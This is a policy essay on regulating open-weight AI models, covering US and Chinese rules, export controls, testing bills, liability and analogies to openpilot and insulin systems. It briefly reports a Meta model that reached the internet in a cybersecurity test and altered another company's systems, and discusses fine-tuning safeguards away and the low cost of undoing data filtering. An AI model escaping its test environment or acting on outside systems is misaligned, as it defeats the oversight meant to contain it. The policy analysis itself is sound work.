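President Trump ordered the review on June 2, 2026, in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Agencies had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The framework applies to models whose cyberattack and defence skills pass a threshold in classified government tests. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for developing or publishing AI models.

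The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. The distinction comes from the framework, which officials wrote later and the White House has kept private. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the framework said that it defines a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release.

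The review is voluntary, so a developer does not avoid any legal duty by publishing weights. But *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only, because the government could respond to a refusal with export controls or other measures. The government had already used export controls on June 12, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

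MacCarthy uses two versions of a Meta model to show how oddly the exclusion can work. Muse Spark 1.1, which is available only through Meta's service, got onto the internet during a badly configured cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. It would be strange to test 1.2 less thoroughly than 1.1 just because anyone will be able to download it.

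The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of the review. Trusted partners get early access to a model partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. They would need early access even more with an open model, because its developer could not withdraw it or monitor its use after release.

Open-weight developers don't necessarily benefit from being left out of the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models, and that some people expected customers to prefer government-approved closed models. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told the industry in August that they were considering extending the framework to open models. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework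 covers among the questions the White House had not answered.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force, the SI Force, has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. It is unclear whether that deadline applies to developers that publish their weights.

### What Washington considered doing about Chinese models

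A voluntary American review was unlikely to cover the open-weight models that most worried US officials, because those models come from China. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and was much cheaper than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The White House's head of science policy accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, a technique called distillation.

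Officials then discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist for Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration dropped these ideas for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. This account comes from The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which draws on New York Times reporting.

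In 2025, a government committee had already approved adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to the Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List, but the administration held off, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. By mid-October 2026, the administration had not listed any company over distillation, as Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

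Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that putting Chinese AI labs on the Entity List would effectively prevent Americans from accessing their models without a licence. That seems too strong for open weights, because the list mainly restricts what people may send to a company, such as chips, not what they may download from it. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is already on the list, but its newest model is the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks that the government's standards institute has identified, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Banning cloud companies from hosting the models would probably have had more effect, since few users own the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3.

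The committees also found that much of American businesses' use of Chinese models is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. The committees therefore titled one group of recommendations "Know What Is Running".

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

On July 24, while officials were debating these measures, technology companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and OpenAI. They argued that open weights let small companies and universities use advanced models without training their own, create competition, and free customers from depending on a single supplier. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to fund computing power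 and shared training data.

The signatories also conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer loses control of them on release and modified versions are difficult to trace. They argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses in a model they can examine. A trade group, the Business Software Alliance, repeated the call for access in December (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

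Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted the government to keep advanced chips from China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

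Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips that people use to run open models and Anthropic competes with those models. But they disagreed less than the publicity suggested. Amodei accepted much of what the letter said about access, competition and customers' control, and the letter did not say that developers should be free to publish without testing.

The signatories and Amodei did disagree about what regulators should do before anyone has shown that open models cause harm. The signatories wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei thought that waiting for such harm could be too late in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence, such as a vaccine, would take years. He did not assume that open models would fail a test, and he mentioned research that might make them safer. The signatories have a better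 case in cybersecurity, where defenders can use a model to find a weakness and repair it within days. Neither argument settles how to regulate a model that is good at both biology and cybersecurity.

### State laws in California and New York

Many AI rules do not distinguish open-weight models from others, as Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) points out. One example is California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which since January 2026 has applied to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a report on each new model by the time they deploy it, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. The state can fine these larger developers up to $1 million per violation.

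SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Anyone who downloads a model's weights can do all of these, so a developer that publishes weights deploys the model, as does one that sells access.

A large developer's framework must explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft. That duty does end when the weights are published, since there is no point in guarding what anyone can download. Developers must still report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, but publication makes incidents harder to discover. A company that hosts its model can see much of what users do with it, while one that published the weights may hear of an incident only from the news, much as Ford learned of a fatal crash from social media.

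New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's law, including its definition of deployment, but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. A federal bill drafted in June 2026 would impose similar duties nationwide, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Neither state requires developers to get approval before a release. A developer could report serious risks and still publish the weights, as long as it followed its own framework. The laws would also be difficult to enforce against a foreign developer. If Moonshot published a model above the threshold without a report, California could seek a penalty only if it had jurisdiction over the company. Even then, it might never collect the money, and the weights would stay online.

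### China's support for openness and its limits

In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for the country to "encourage open source and openness". This was in the first of his four points about AI, and the second was about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so its officials presumably considered the risks of Kimi K3 acceptable.

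Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Chinese officials' minds. People in China go through several layers of identity checks to get online and reach a large audience, and the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks it more plausible that officials would act once open models could seriously threaten Chinese interests through cyberattacks. Beijing also might not want to lose the benefits of open release, which puts Chinese technology into products around the world and attracts investors to Chinese startups, whose limited supply of chips makes it hard to serve customers while training new models.

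China's 2023 regulation on generative AI applies mainly to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, and Article 2 exempts companies that develop the technology without offering such a service. A lab that only posted its weights would probably be exempt, and whoever hosted the model for Chinese users would have to comply instead. The exemption makes little practical difference to a lab that also runs its own chatbot.

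In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, so Kimi K3's published weights would presumably be exempt. A new model might not be, because the draft also provides simplified licensing for open-source exports, which would be unnecessary if they needed no licence. If Beijing adopts these rules, a Chinese lab may need permission to publish a model abroad but could still sell foreign customers access through a website or programming interface, which the draft doesn't cover.

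### Can a developer avoid a duty by publishing weights?

In a few cases, a developer can escape a rule by releasing a model openly. American export law is probably the clearest example. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 through its service. But under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules don't apply to unclassified software and technology once it is available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. If weights count as software or technology, Anthropic could apparently have avoided the licence requirement by posting them publicly. Foreigners could then have done far more with the models than the service allowed.

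A developer whose licence restricts who may pass the weights on might not qualify for this exclusion. The Commerce Department could also amend the regulation to control published weights, as it already does for certain published encryption software and some files for making guns. Developers would probably challenge such a change under the First Amendment.

| Rule | Does publishing weights avoid the duty? | Clause that decides it |
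|---|---|---|
| US federal review | Reportedly yes, but taking part is voluntary | Definition of a covered model as closed-source |
| US export licensing | Probably | Section 734.7, on published software and technology |
| California's SB 53 | No, except for protecting weights from theft | Definition of "deploy" |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Similar definition of "deploy" |
| EU AI Act | Only for two documentation duties, and not if the model poses systemic risk | Article 53(2) |
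| China's 2023 regulation on generative AI | Probably, if the developer offers no public service in China | Article 2 |
| China's draft export controls | Probably not for a new model | Exemption for technology already public |

Some of these gaps may be accidental. Officials who write rules for services and exports tend to assume that a company controls the product and has customers, an assumption that doesn't fit a published file. California's legislators avoided the problem by listing what the recipient can do with the model, without asking how the developer makes money from it.

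A developer can also lose an exemption by attaching conditions to its weights. The House committees found that new licences for some Chinese models require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. In the European Commission's view, a licence with that kind of condition isn't open enough for the AI Act's exemption.

### Testing before release

MacCarthy wants Congress to require developers to test their models and reduce the risks before release, whether or not they publish the weights. The government would ban any model that failed. A similar proposal in Just Security would require every model sold or offered in the United States, including Chinese models, to pass the tests. Amodei would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

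Three bills before Congress in December 2026 take this approach. According to Hashim and colleagues, all of them would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, unlike a Senate draft described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. They differ in what a developer would have to do:

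- Under the MONITOR Act, it would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- Under the SAFE AI Act, it would have to admit government evaluators, who would test a model before the company used it internally or released it. The model would have to meet federal safety standards.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, independent organisations would verify models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards.

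The best argument for putting duties on the upstream developer is that it is the last party able to prevent a release. Before publication, one company holds the weights, knows how it trained them and usually has the money to test them. Afterwards, nobody can recall the copies, whereas a developer that sells access to a closed model can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. This is a reason to test open models more carefully than closed ones.

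Critics object that tests would be pointless because users can remove an open model's safeguards. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or distilling them into new models. That is true but a weak answer, because fine-tuning a closed model normally goes through the developer's own service, and the developer can notice it and close the account. A better answer would be to test the model with its safeguards removed. This would show the regulator, before the weights are public, how much the model could help an attacker. If it couldn't help much, it would matter less that the safeguards are easy to remove.

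A ban on models that fail would be harder to enforce. MacCarthy would enforce it through hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where people download weights, and through cloud companies that rent out computing power. He compares the ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people evade them. The comparison is reasonable for ordinary crime, where a law is worthwhile if it stops most offenders, but weaker for a model that could help build a biological weapon, because a single offender with a copy might be enough.

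American law also can't easily reach a foreign website or cloud provider. MacCarthy and Amodei both conclude that testing would eventually need China's cooperation. Both think cooperation is possible on narrow dangers such as biological weapons, which threaten China too. MacCarthy adds that the United States gives away bargaining power by exempting open models from its own review.

### Duties for people who modify models

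An upstream developer can test only the model it releases. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines what to do about downstream developers, who can make the model more capable or weaken its safety features. If they do, rules for the upstream developer may achieve little.

Williams and her co-authors nevertheless prefer limited measures. Downstream developers are numerous and varied, and their number is growing fast, so a regulator would struggle to supervise them all. Most are harmless, and a duty to test every modification would burden someone who adapts a model to summarise legal documents as much as someone who trains it to write malware. The researchers expect that upstream developers will have to reduce the risks of later modification, for example by restricting which modifications are possible. Governments could also issue voluntary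 guidance and clarify how negligence law applies. Direct regulation might be warranted where a downstream developer can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

That exception could be large for open-weight models. A company that offers fine-tuning through its own service can refuse a dangerous request, but once it publishes the weights, it can no longer restrict what people do to them. Downstream developers can then fine-tune the model in dangerous ways, and that ability might justify regulating them.

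A narrow duty could still avoid most of the practical problems. Legislators could limit it to people who publish a modified version of one of the most capable models after removing its safeguards or training it for something dangerous, such as finding ways to break into computers. They would have to test the modified version and report the results before publishing it. If they didn't, hosting sites would have to take the model down, and an injured person could use the failure as evidence of negligence. Someone who fine-tuned a model for private use would have no duties.

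The rule would be fair, because the person who removes a safeguard does so knowingly and chooses to publish the result. It would do little about someone who publishes anonymously from another country. But popular modified models are usually hosted on a few well-known websites, and removing them from those sites would at least make them harder to find.

### Responsibility according to control

Another approach makes each party responsible for the choices it controls. A supporter of open weights used this principle as the title of a blog post, *Responsibility follows control*. The approach is attractive because it works for both open and closed models, and doesn't make the original developer responsible for everything that strangers do with its work.

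Suppose an American lab publishes a model that refuses to help with break-ins. A student fine-tunes the refusals away and posts the result. A hosting company rents out the student's version, and one of its customers uses it to rob a bank's computer system. The responsibilities might look like this:

| Party | Choice it controls | When it must act | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Whether to publish, and after which tests | Before release | Fines, or liability for careless testing |
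| Student | Whether to remove the refusals and share the result | Before posting | Liability for negligence |
| Hosting company | Which models it offers and to whom | While it hosts the model | Fines, or an order to stop |
| Customer | What to do with the model | At the time of use | Prosecution |

The hosting company may be the most useful party to regulate. It can see what its customers do and cut them off, and unlike the student, it probably has money and a known address. If the customer ran the model on his own hardware, though, nobody could monitor his use or cut him off.

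The principle is harder to apply to the lab. The lab had complete control over its model when it decided to publish it, and it could have foreseen that someone would remove the refusals. It might argue that it should bear no responsibility because it no longer controlled the model at the time of the robbery. But if responsibility depended on control at the time of the harm, a developer could escape it by giving up control. The principle works only if legislators look at the control each party had when it made its own choice.

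It also includes no method for dividing the bank's losses, so a court would still have to decide how much the lab's release contributed compared with the student's change. Like the cyclist hit by a car running a modified version of openpilot, the bank might find that the party most to blame has no money.

### Release conditions that tighten with capability

*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models openly. It rejects a general choice between open and closed models and proposes a tiered approach, in which a developer would share a model's weights only if a rigorous risk assessment provided credible evidence that the risks can be mitigated.

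In a simple version, a developer could publish a weak model freely. Before publishing a more capable one, it would have to test the model and publish the results. Before releasing a model with dangerous capabilities, it would have to show a regulator that the danger would remain acceptable even after people modified the weights. A developer that couldn't show this could still sell monitored access. Since nobody can reverse a release, the fine for publishing anyway would have to be large enough to deter a rich company.

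A tiered system has an advantage over a single pass-or-fail test because the same model can be safe enough for one kind of release and too dangerous for another. A developer that hosts a model can block users who ask for help with a virus. Under a single test, a regulator would either ban the hosted version unnecessarily or allow the weights to be released. Most open models would also stay in the lowest tier, so the startups and researchers who depend on them would notice little change.

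Deciding where each tier begins is the hard part. Legislators in Europe and California both use training compute, which is easy to measure, but distillation lets a developer build a capable model with less of it. Tests measure danger more directly, but they cost more, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

A tier can also become outdated. If a Chinese lab has already published a model with some dangerous ability, keeping an American model with the same ability closed protects people much less. Researchers from Stanford and Princeton use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a release adds to what people can already do, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. A regulator that judged each model only by marginal risk would have to loosen its conditions every time another country published a dangerous model, but ignoring marginal risk would mainly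 hold back developers in the regulator's own country.

### A safe harbour from lawsuits

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour that would protect developers of open-weight models from lawsuits, whereas the other proposals add duties. The paper proposes this in response to Chinese labs being the world's default source of open models.

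A safe harbour law exempts people who meet certain conditions from liability for specified harms. With such a law for open weights, an American developer might qualify by testing its model before release, publishing the results and warning users about known dangers. Nobody could then sue it over harm caused by later modifications or criminal use. A developer that skipped the tests would pay no fine and could still release its model, but it would have to defend itself under ordinary negligence law.

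A liability shield that depended on testing and disclosure could lead to more testing by easing the problem Ramakrishnan raised, that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating dangers. It would also raise fewer First Amendment problems than a licensing scheme.

Protection from lawsuits probably wouldn't produce many more American open models. The House committees blamed the lack of a competitive American alternative on price and performance, and reported that Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support. Legal protection wouldn't make training a model cheaper. It might matter more to a company whose lawyers advise against publishing models at all, as food companies' lawyers once advised against donating food.

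Victims would bear the losses. If the student with the modified model has no money and the lab has a shield, the bank bears its own loss. A bank can insure against that, but someone harmed by a virus or a failed power grid may not be able to. Congress could reduce this problem by denying the shield to grossly negligent developers, as it did to grossly negligent food donors in 1996, or by requiring developers who want the shield to pay into a compensation fund.

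The SAFE AI Act would move liability in the opposite direction by holding developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is fairly simple when the developer runs the model, but for open weights the Act would have to specify whether a model that someone else has modified still counts as the original developer's.

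## Which lessons from cars and insulin pumps apply to open-weight AI

People have used openpilot and home-built insulin systems for about ten years, long enough to show what regulators can still do after a release. Much of this experience applies to businesses that build open-weight models into products, but rather little applies to someone who downloads a model to do harm.

| | openpilot and its forks | Home-built insulin systems | Open-weight AI models |
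|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets hurt | Driver, passengers, other road users | Mostly the user, sometimes the user's child | The user, or strangers in any country |
| What a user needs | A supported car and a $799 device | A compatible pump and sensor, and weeks of learning | A laptop for small models, rented or expensive hardware for the largest |
| Where the limits sit | Separate code on the panda | Dosing code, plus the pump's own maximum | Mostly in the weights |
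| Updates after release | comma.ai can send them, but forks may not adopt them | Each user installs them | The developer can publish a new version but can't withdraw the old one |
| Tracing harm | The car and device are at the scene, though the fork may be hard to identify | The patient is known, but often not the faulty part | Very hard if the user ran the model privately |
| Remaining chokepoints | The device and the car | The pump and the sensor | Hosting sites, cloud companies, chips, and services an attacker has to go through |

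The number of cars and pumps limits how much damage openpilot or a dosing app can do. A faulty fork endangers people near a car that runs it, and a faulty app endangers the person wearing the pump. But someone with a model's weights can run as many copies as they can pay for. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute had models attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. One attempt with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), cost an estimated $46. The model got only part of the way through the attack, but at that price a criminal could probably afford a hundred attempts.

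### Accidents and misuse

comma.ai's fork rules, AAPS's eleven stages and the FDA's warning all address people who want the software to work safely. A driver who weakens openpilot's monitoring may be reckless, but he is in the car too. Parents who set a limit on active insulin want it to hold. Warnings, training and cautious default settings have some effect on such people because they have their own reasons to pay attention. Someone who uses a model to break into a bank wants the limits gone.

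The car and insulin cases offer almost no evidence about people who intend harm. NHTSA is investigating crashes, and the FDA's warning followed an accidental overdose. Health Canada came closest to addressing deliberate misuse when it warned that an outsider might change the settings on an old pump, but that weakness was in the pump, not in anyone's published code.

Open-weight models can cause accidents too, and the older cases are useful here. *Beyond the Binary* cites research showing that users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. A company that trains a model on its own customer emails could do this without knowing it. A testing rule like comma.ai's would make sense for businesses that fine-tune models, but it would require better tests than the current ones.

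In August 2026, researchers at the firm Dream found that someone had already used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). People disagree about how much such attacks will add to the total. Nathan Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) revisits Lambert's earlier claim that the predicted disaster was not happening. Lambert judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had reached the hacking ability that made Anthropic's Mythos so alarming in April, yet more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, there was little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed in October. Lambert largely stood by the claim but admitted to being nervous about it.

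Lambert's observation counts against the idea that publishing a model like Mythos would cripple the internet within weeks. But a month is a short time, and companies often discover break-ins late or keep quiet about them.

The argument for tolerating home-built insulin systems does not apply well to misuse of open-weight AI, because the patients who took most of the risk also got the benefit. If an attacker uses a free model to lock a hospital's computers, the hospital is harmed and gets no benefit from that model, though its security staff may use open models themselves.

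### A model's refusals are part of its weights

A language model has no separate safety component like the panda unless someone adds one. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by using examples, and this training adjusts the same numbers that hold its knowledge of chemistry and programming. The model then tends to refuse, but there is no separate file of rules that an engineer could read and leave alone while changing everything else.

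Putting safety limits in separate code doesn't stop a determined user either, since anyone can raise the steering limit in openpilot's safety code. But it lets people change the rest of the system without affecting those limits. A developer who retrains a language model has to test its refusals again, and no test can cover everything people might ask.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task during AISI's evaluation, but not firmly enough to stop the testers from completing their work. An attacker may not need to remove a model's safeguards personally. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of altered models with their safeguards deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Downloading one is much like installing a fork of openpilot from a web address, because in both cases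 the user benefits from someone else's skill.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a copy to carry out malicious tasks under controlled conditions, to see how dangerous a modified version might become. It concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues object that this baseline keeps changing and that nobody outside OpenAI oversaw the decision. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI's method seems right to methodical critics and developers only if someone independent can check the result, as the testing bills in Congress would provide.

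### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous things. This is like building a pump that holds very little insulin, whereas a refusal is like a cap on the pump's rate.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with the aim that they would know little about topics close to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, about 8% of the training documents. A gentler version used a second program to review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

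The filtered models did much worse on questions about the unwanted topics, but O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of ability elsewhere. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge through further training. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer.

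Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost an attacker less than $100. They agree that strict filtering is the most durable safeguard anyone has developed for open weights. The two papers differ mainly in what they measure, and a dollar figure is more useful to a regulator.

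Maiwald and colleagues also ran their own experiment on models that learn from protein sequences. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out these proteins worked better as the models grew. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on viral proteins from the smallest size to the largest, but 99% as much on other proteins. Restoring the lost ability also cost more for larger models, but at most about $80 even for the largest.

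Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a model as large as Kimi K3, which has about 900 times as many parameters as the model tested. If the cost rose in proportion to size, restoring the knowledge would cost roughly $75,000, but this is a crude guess because language models and protein models may behave differently. That price would deter most amateurs but not a government. The estimates also assume that the attacker has suitable data and knows how to train a model, which may be a bigger obstacle than the money.

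Filtering has two other weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool, so filtering is most useful for knowledge that is hard to find. It also seems better suited to biology than to hacking. A developer can remove texts about viruses from a general model's training data without much loss, but a model that is good at programming will probably also be good at finding bugs.

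A newer technique confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so the developer can remove that part before publication. Maiwald and colleagues point out that this yields two models from one training run. The developer could publish the reduced model and offer the full one only to vetted users, which would fit a tiered release system.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the American government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet criteria for performance and safety. This could give well-meaning users a safer model to build on, somewhat as patients got a reviewed version of Loop, but an attacker would choose whichever model had the fewest restrictions.

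### Putting a safety layer around an agent

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. A separate program can therefore check each action at the tool, much as the panda checks commands on their way to the car.

Suppose a shop owner runs an open-weight model on her own computer to pay invoices. She installs a small program that allows only payments of up to €1,000 to her regular suppliers. The model misreads an invoice for €480 as €4,800, and the program blocks the payment. If the model had read it as €840, the program would have let the mistake through, just as the panda lets openpilot drive into a parked car if the commands are within the panda's limits. She can later replace the model with a newer one, and the payment limits will still work.

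A layer like this is practical when the harm comes from an action that someone can define in advance. Payments are easy to define, but emails are harder because the same sentence can be an honest request or part of a fraud. If a model explains how to make a virus, there may be no action to block, since the user carries out the steps.

Who controls the layer also matters. The shop owner can raise her limit or delete the program, which is acceptable if the aim is to protect her from accidents. A thief who ran the same model would not install the program. But the shop owner's bank can refuse payments above its own limit, whatever software ordered them, and neither she nor the thief can change that limit. A cloud company that hosts an agent can likewise impose checks that its customer can't remove.

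Regulators who want a safety layer to survive open release should therefore put it in a service the agent needs rather than rely on the model. The FDA's rules for insulin systems are a useful precedent. The agency reviews a pump for safe use with more than one dosing algorithm, and a financial regulator could similarly set standards for payment services that accept orders from any agent. The precedent is incomplete because the FDA also reviews the algorithm.

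### Who can still enforce a rule after release

The pump was an obvious chokepoint for home-built insulin systems because every user needed one and only a few companies made them. Open-weight AI has no single equivalent. Hackers do not need a comparable supplier, but someone who used a model to help design a virus would still need DNA, and most people would have to order it from a company. Özcan and colleagues recommend more rigorous screening of such orders. Screening would work whichever model the customer had used, and nobody would need to recall any weights.

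Companies that build open models into their products are the easiest to regulate, because they can be identified and have customers and usually some money. A regulator can treat a company that sells a medical chatbot as the product's manufacturer, as the FDA did with Tidepool and Loop, without deciding whether the developer of the weights is also responsible. This approach addresses many accidents, but it does not cover people who use the weights directly.

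The thousands of altered models on Hugging Face suggest that hosting sites are not yet much of a barrier. Licence terms are even weaker. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models even though their licence prohibited military use.

Cloud companies can enforce rules only for the short time that the best open models need hardware few people own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models of any kind within a year or less. If an open model with a given ability appears about four months after the first closed one, cloud companies have perhaps eight more months to watch or refuse most of its users before a gaming computer may be enough to run a model with that ability. The Biden administration proposed that American cloud companies report certain foreign customers,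 but the rule never took effect.

Chips are scarcer and easier to count. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. The American government can slow the training of the next Chinese model by restricting chip exports. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, concludes that such controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership. Some chips also reach China despite the controls. Stewart (2026), in an October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

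Even without smuggling, chip controls would do little to stop a single attacker from using a model that is already public. Running the model for one person takes far fewer chips than training it did. Cutting off the supply of pumps might eventually have ended home-built insulin systems, but chips have too many other uses to cut off their supply.

### Export controls on the models themselves

*Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) describes a far worse record for export controls on software and data than for controls on physical goods. Just Security noted that the Biden administration's framework for controlling exports of model weights covered only closed models.

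Lawfare described the Commerce Department's June 2026 restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model and not just to chips. The department feared there might be a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. The next day, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised that any business could download it. The government lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, once Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere.

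That argument was weak in June. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By November the argument was much stronger. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newest open-weight model matched Mythos 5 at attacking three simulated networks. About five months after the American government tried to keep Mythos 5 from foreigners, any of them could download a model about as good at this kind of attack.

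Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The timing in this case suggests that restricting access to a closed model can delay the spread of an ability by a few months at best. Whether that delay justifies the burden on the company's customers depends on how governments use the time.

### How long the delay is and what it is good for

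Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend on what the researchers measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had first reached its score on the index 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These gaps grow every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi's gap was 64 days when its weights came out.

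Epoch AI put open-weight models' average lag at four months in May 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. The lag seems to be somewhat longer for cyberattacks. AISI measured 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and its later test of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggested that the gap had broadly held. Lee and Barry (2026) found a similar lag in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. All these estimates use publicly available models. AI companies may have had stronger private models for some time, so the true lag could be longer.

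A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. When NIST, the American standards institute, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack with 32 steps, the model reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

AISI describes the gap as preparation time. A government that tests a new closed model learns roughly what capabilities anyone will be able to download three to seven months later. It can warn hospitals and power companies, and defenders can use the closed model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. Developers of open models can add to this time, as Z.ai did by first giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and publishing the weights later.

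Regulators had years to respond to home-built insulin systems, which did not become much more dangerous in the meantime. Three to seven months is too short to draft a law, and probably too short for most regulations, so governments would have to agree on the response in advance. For example, a rule could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to tighten their screening within 60 days if any model, open or closed, scored above a set level on a government test of biological skills.

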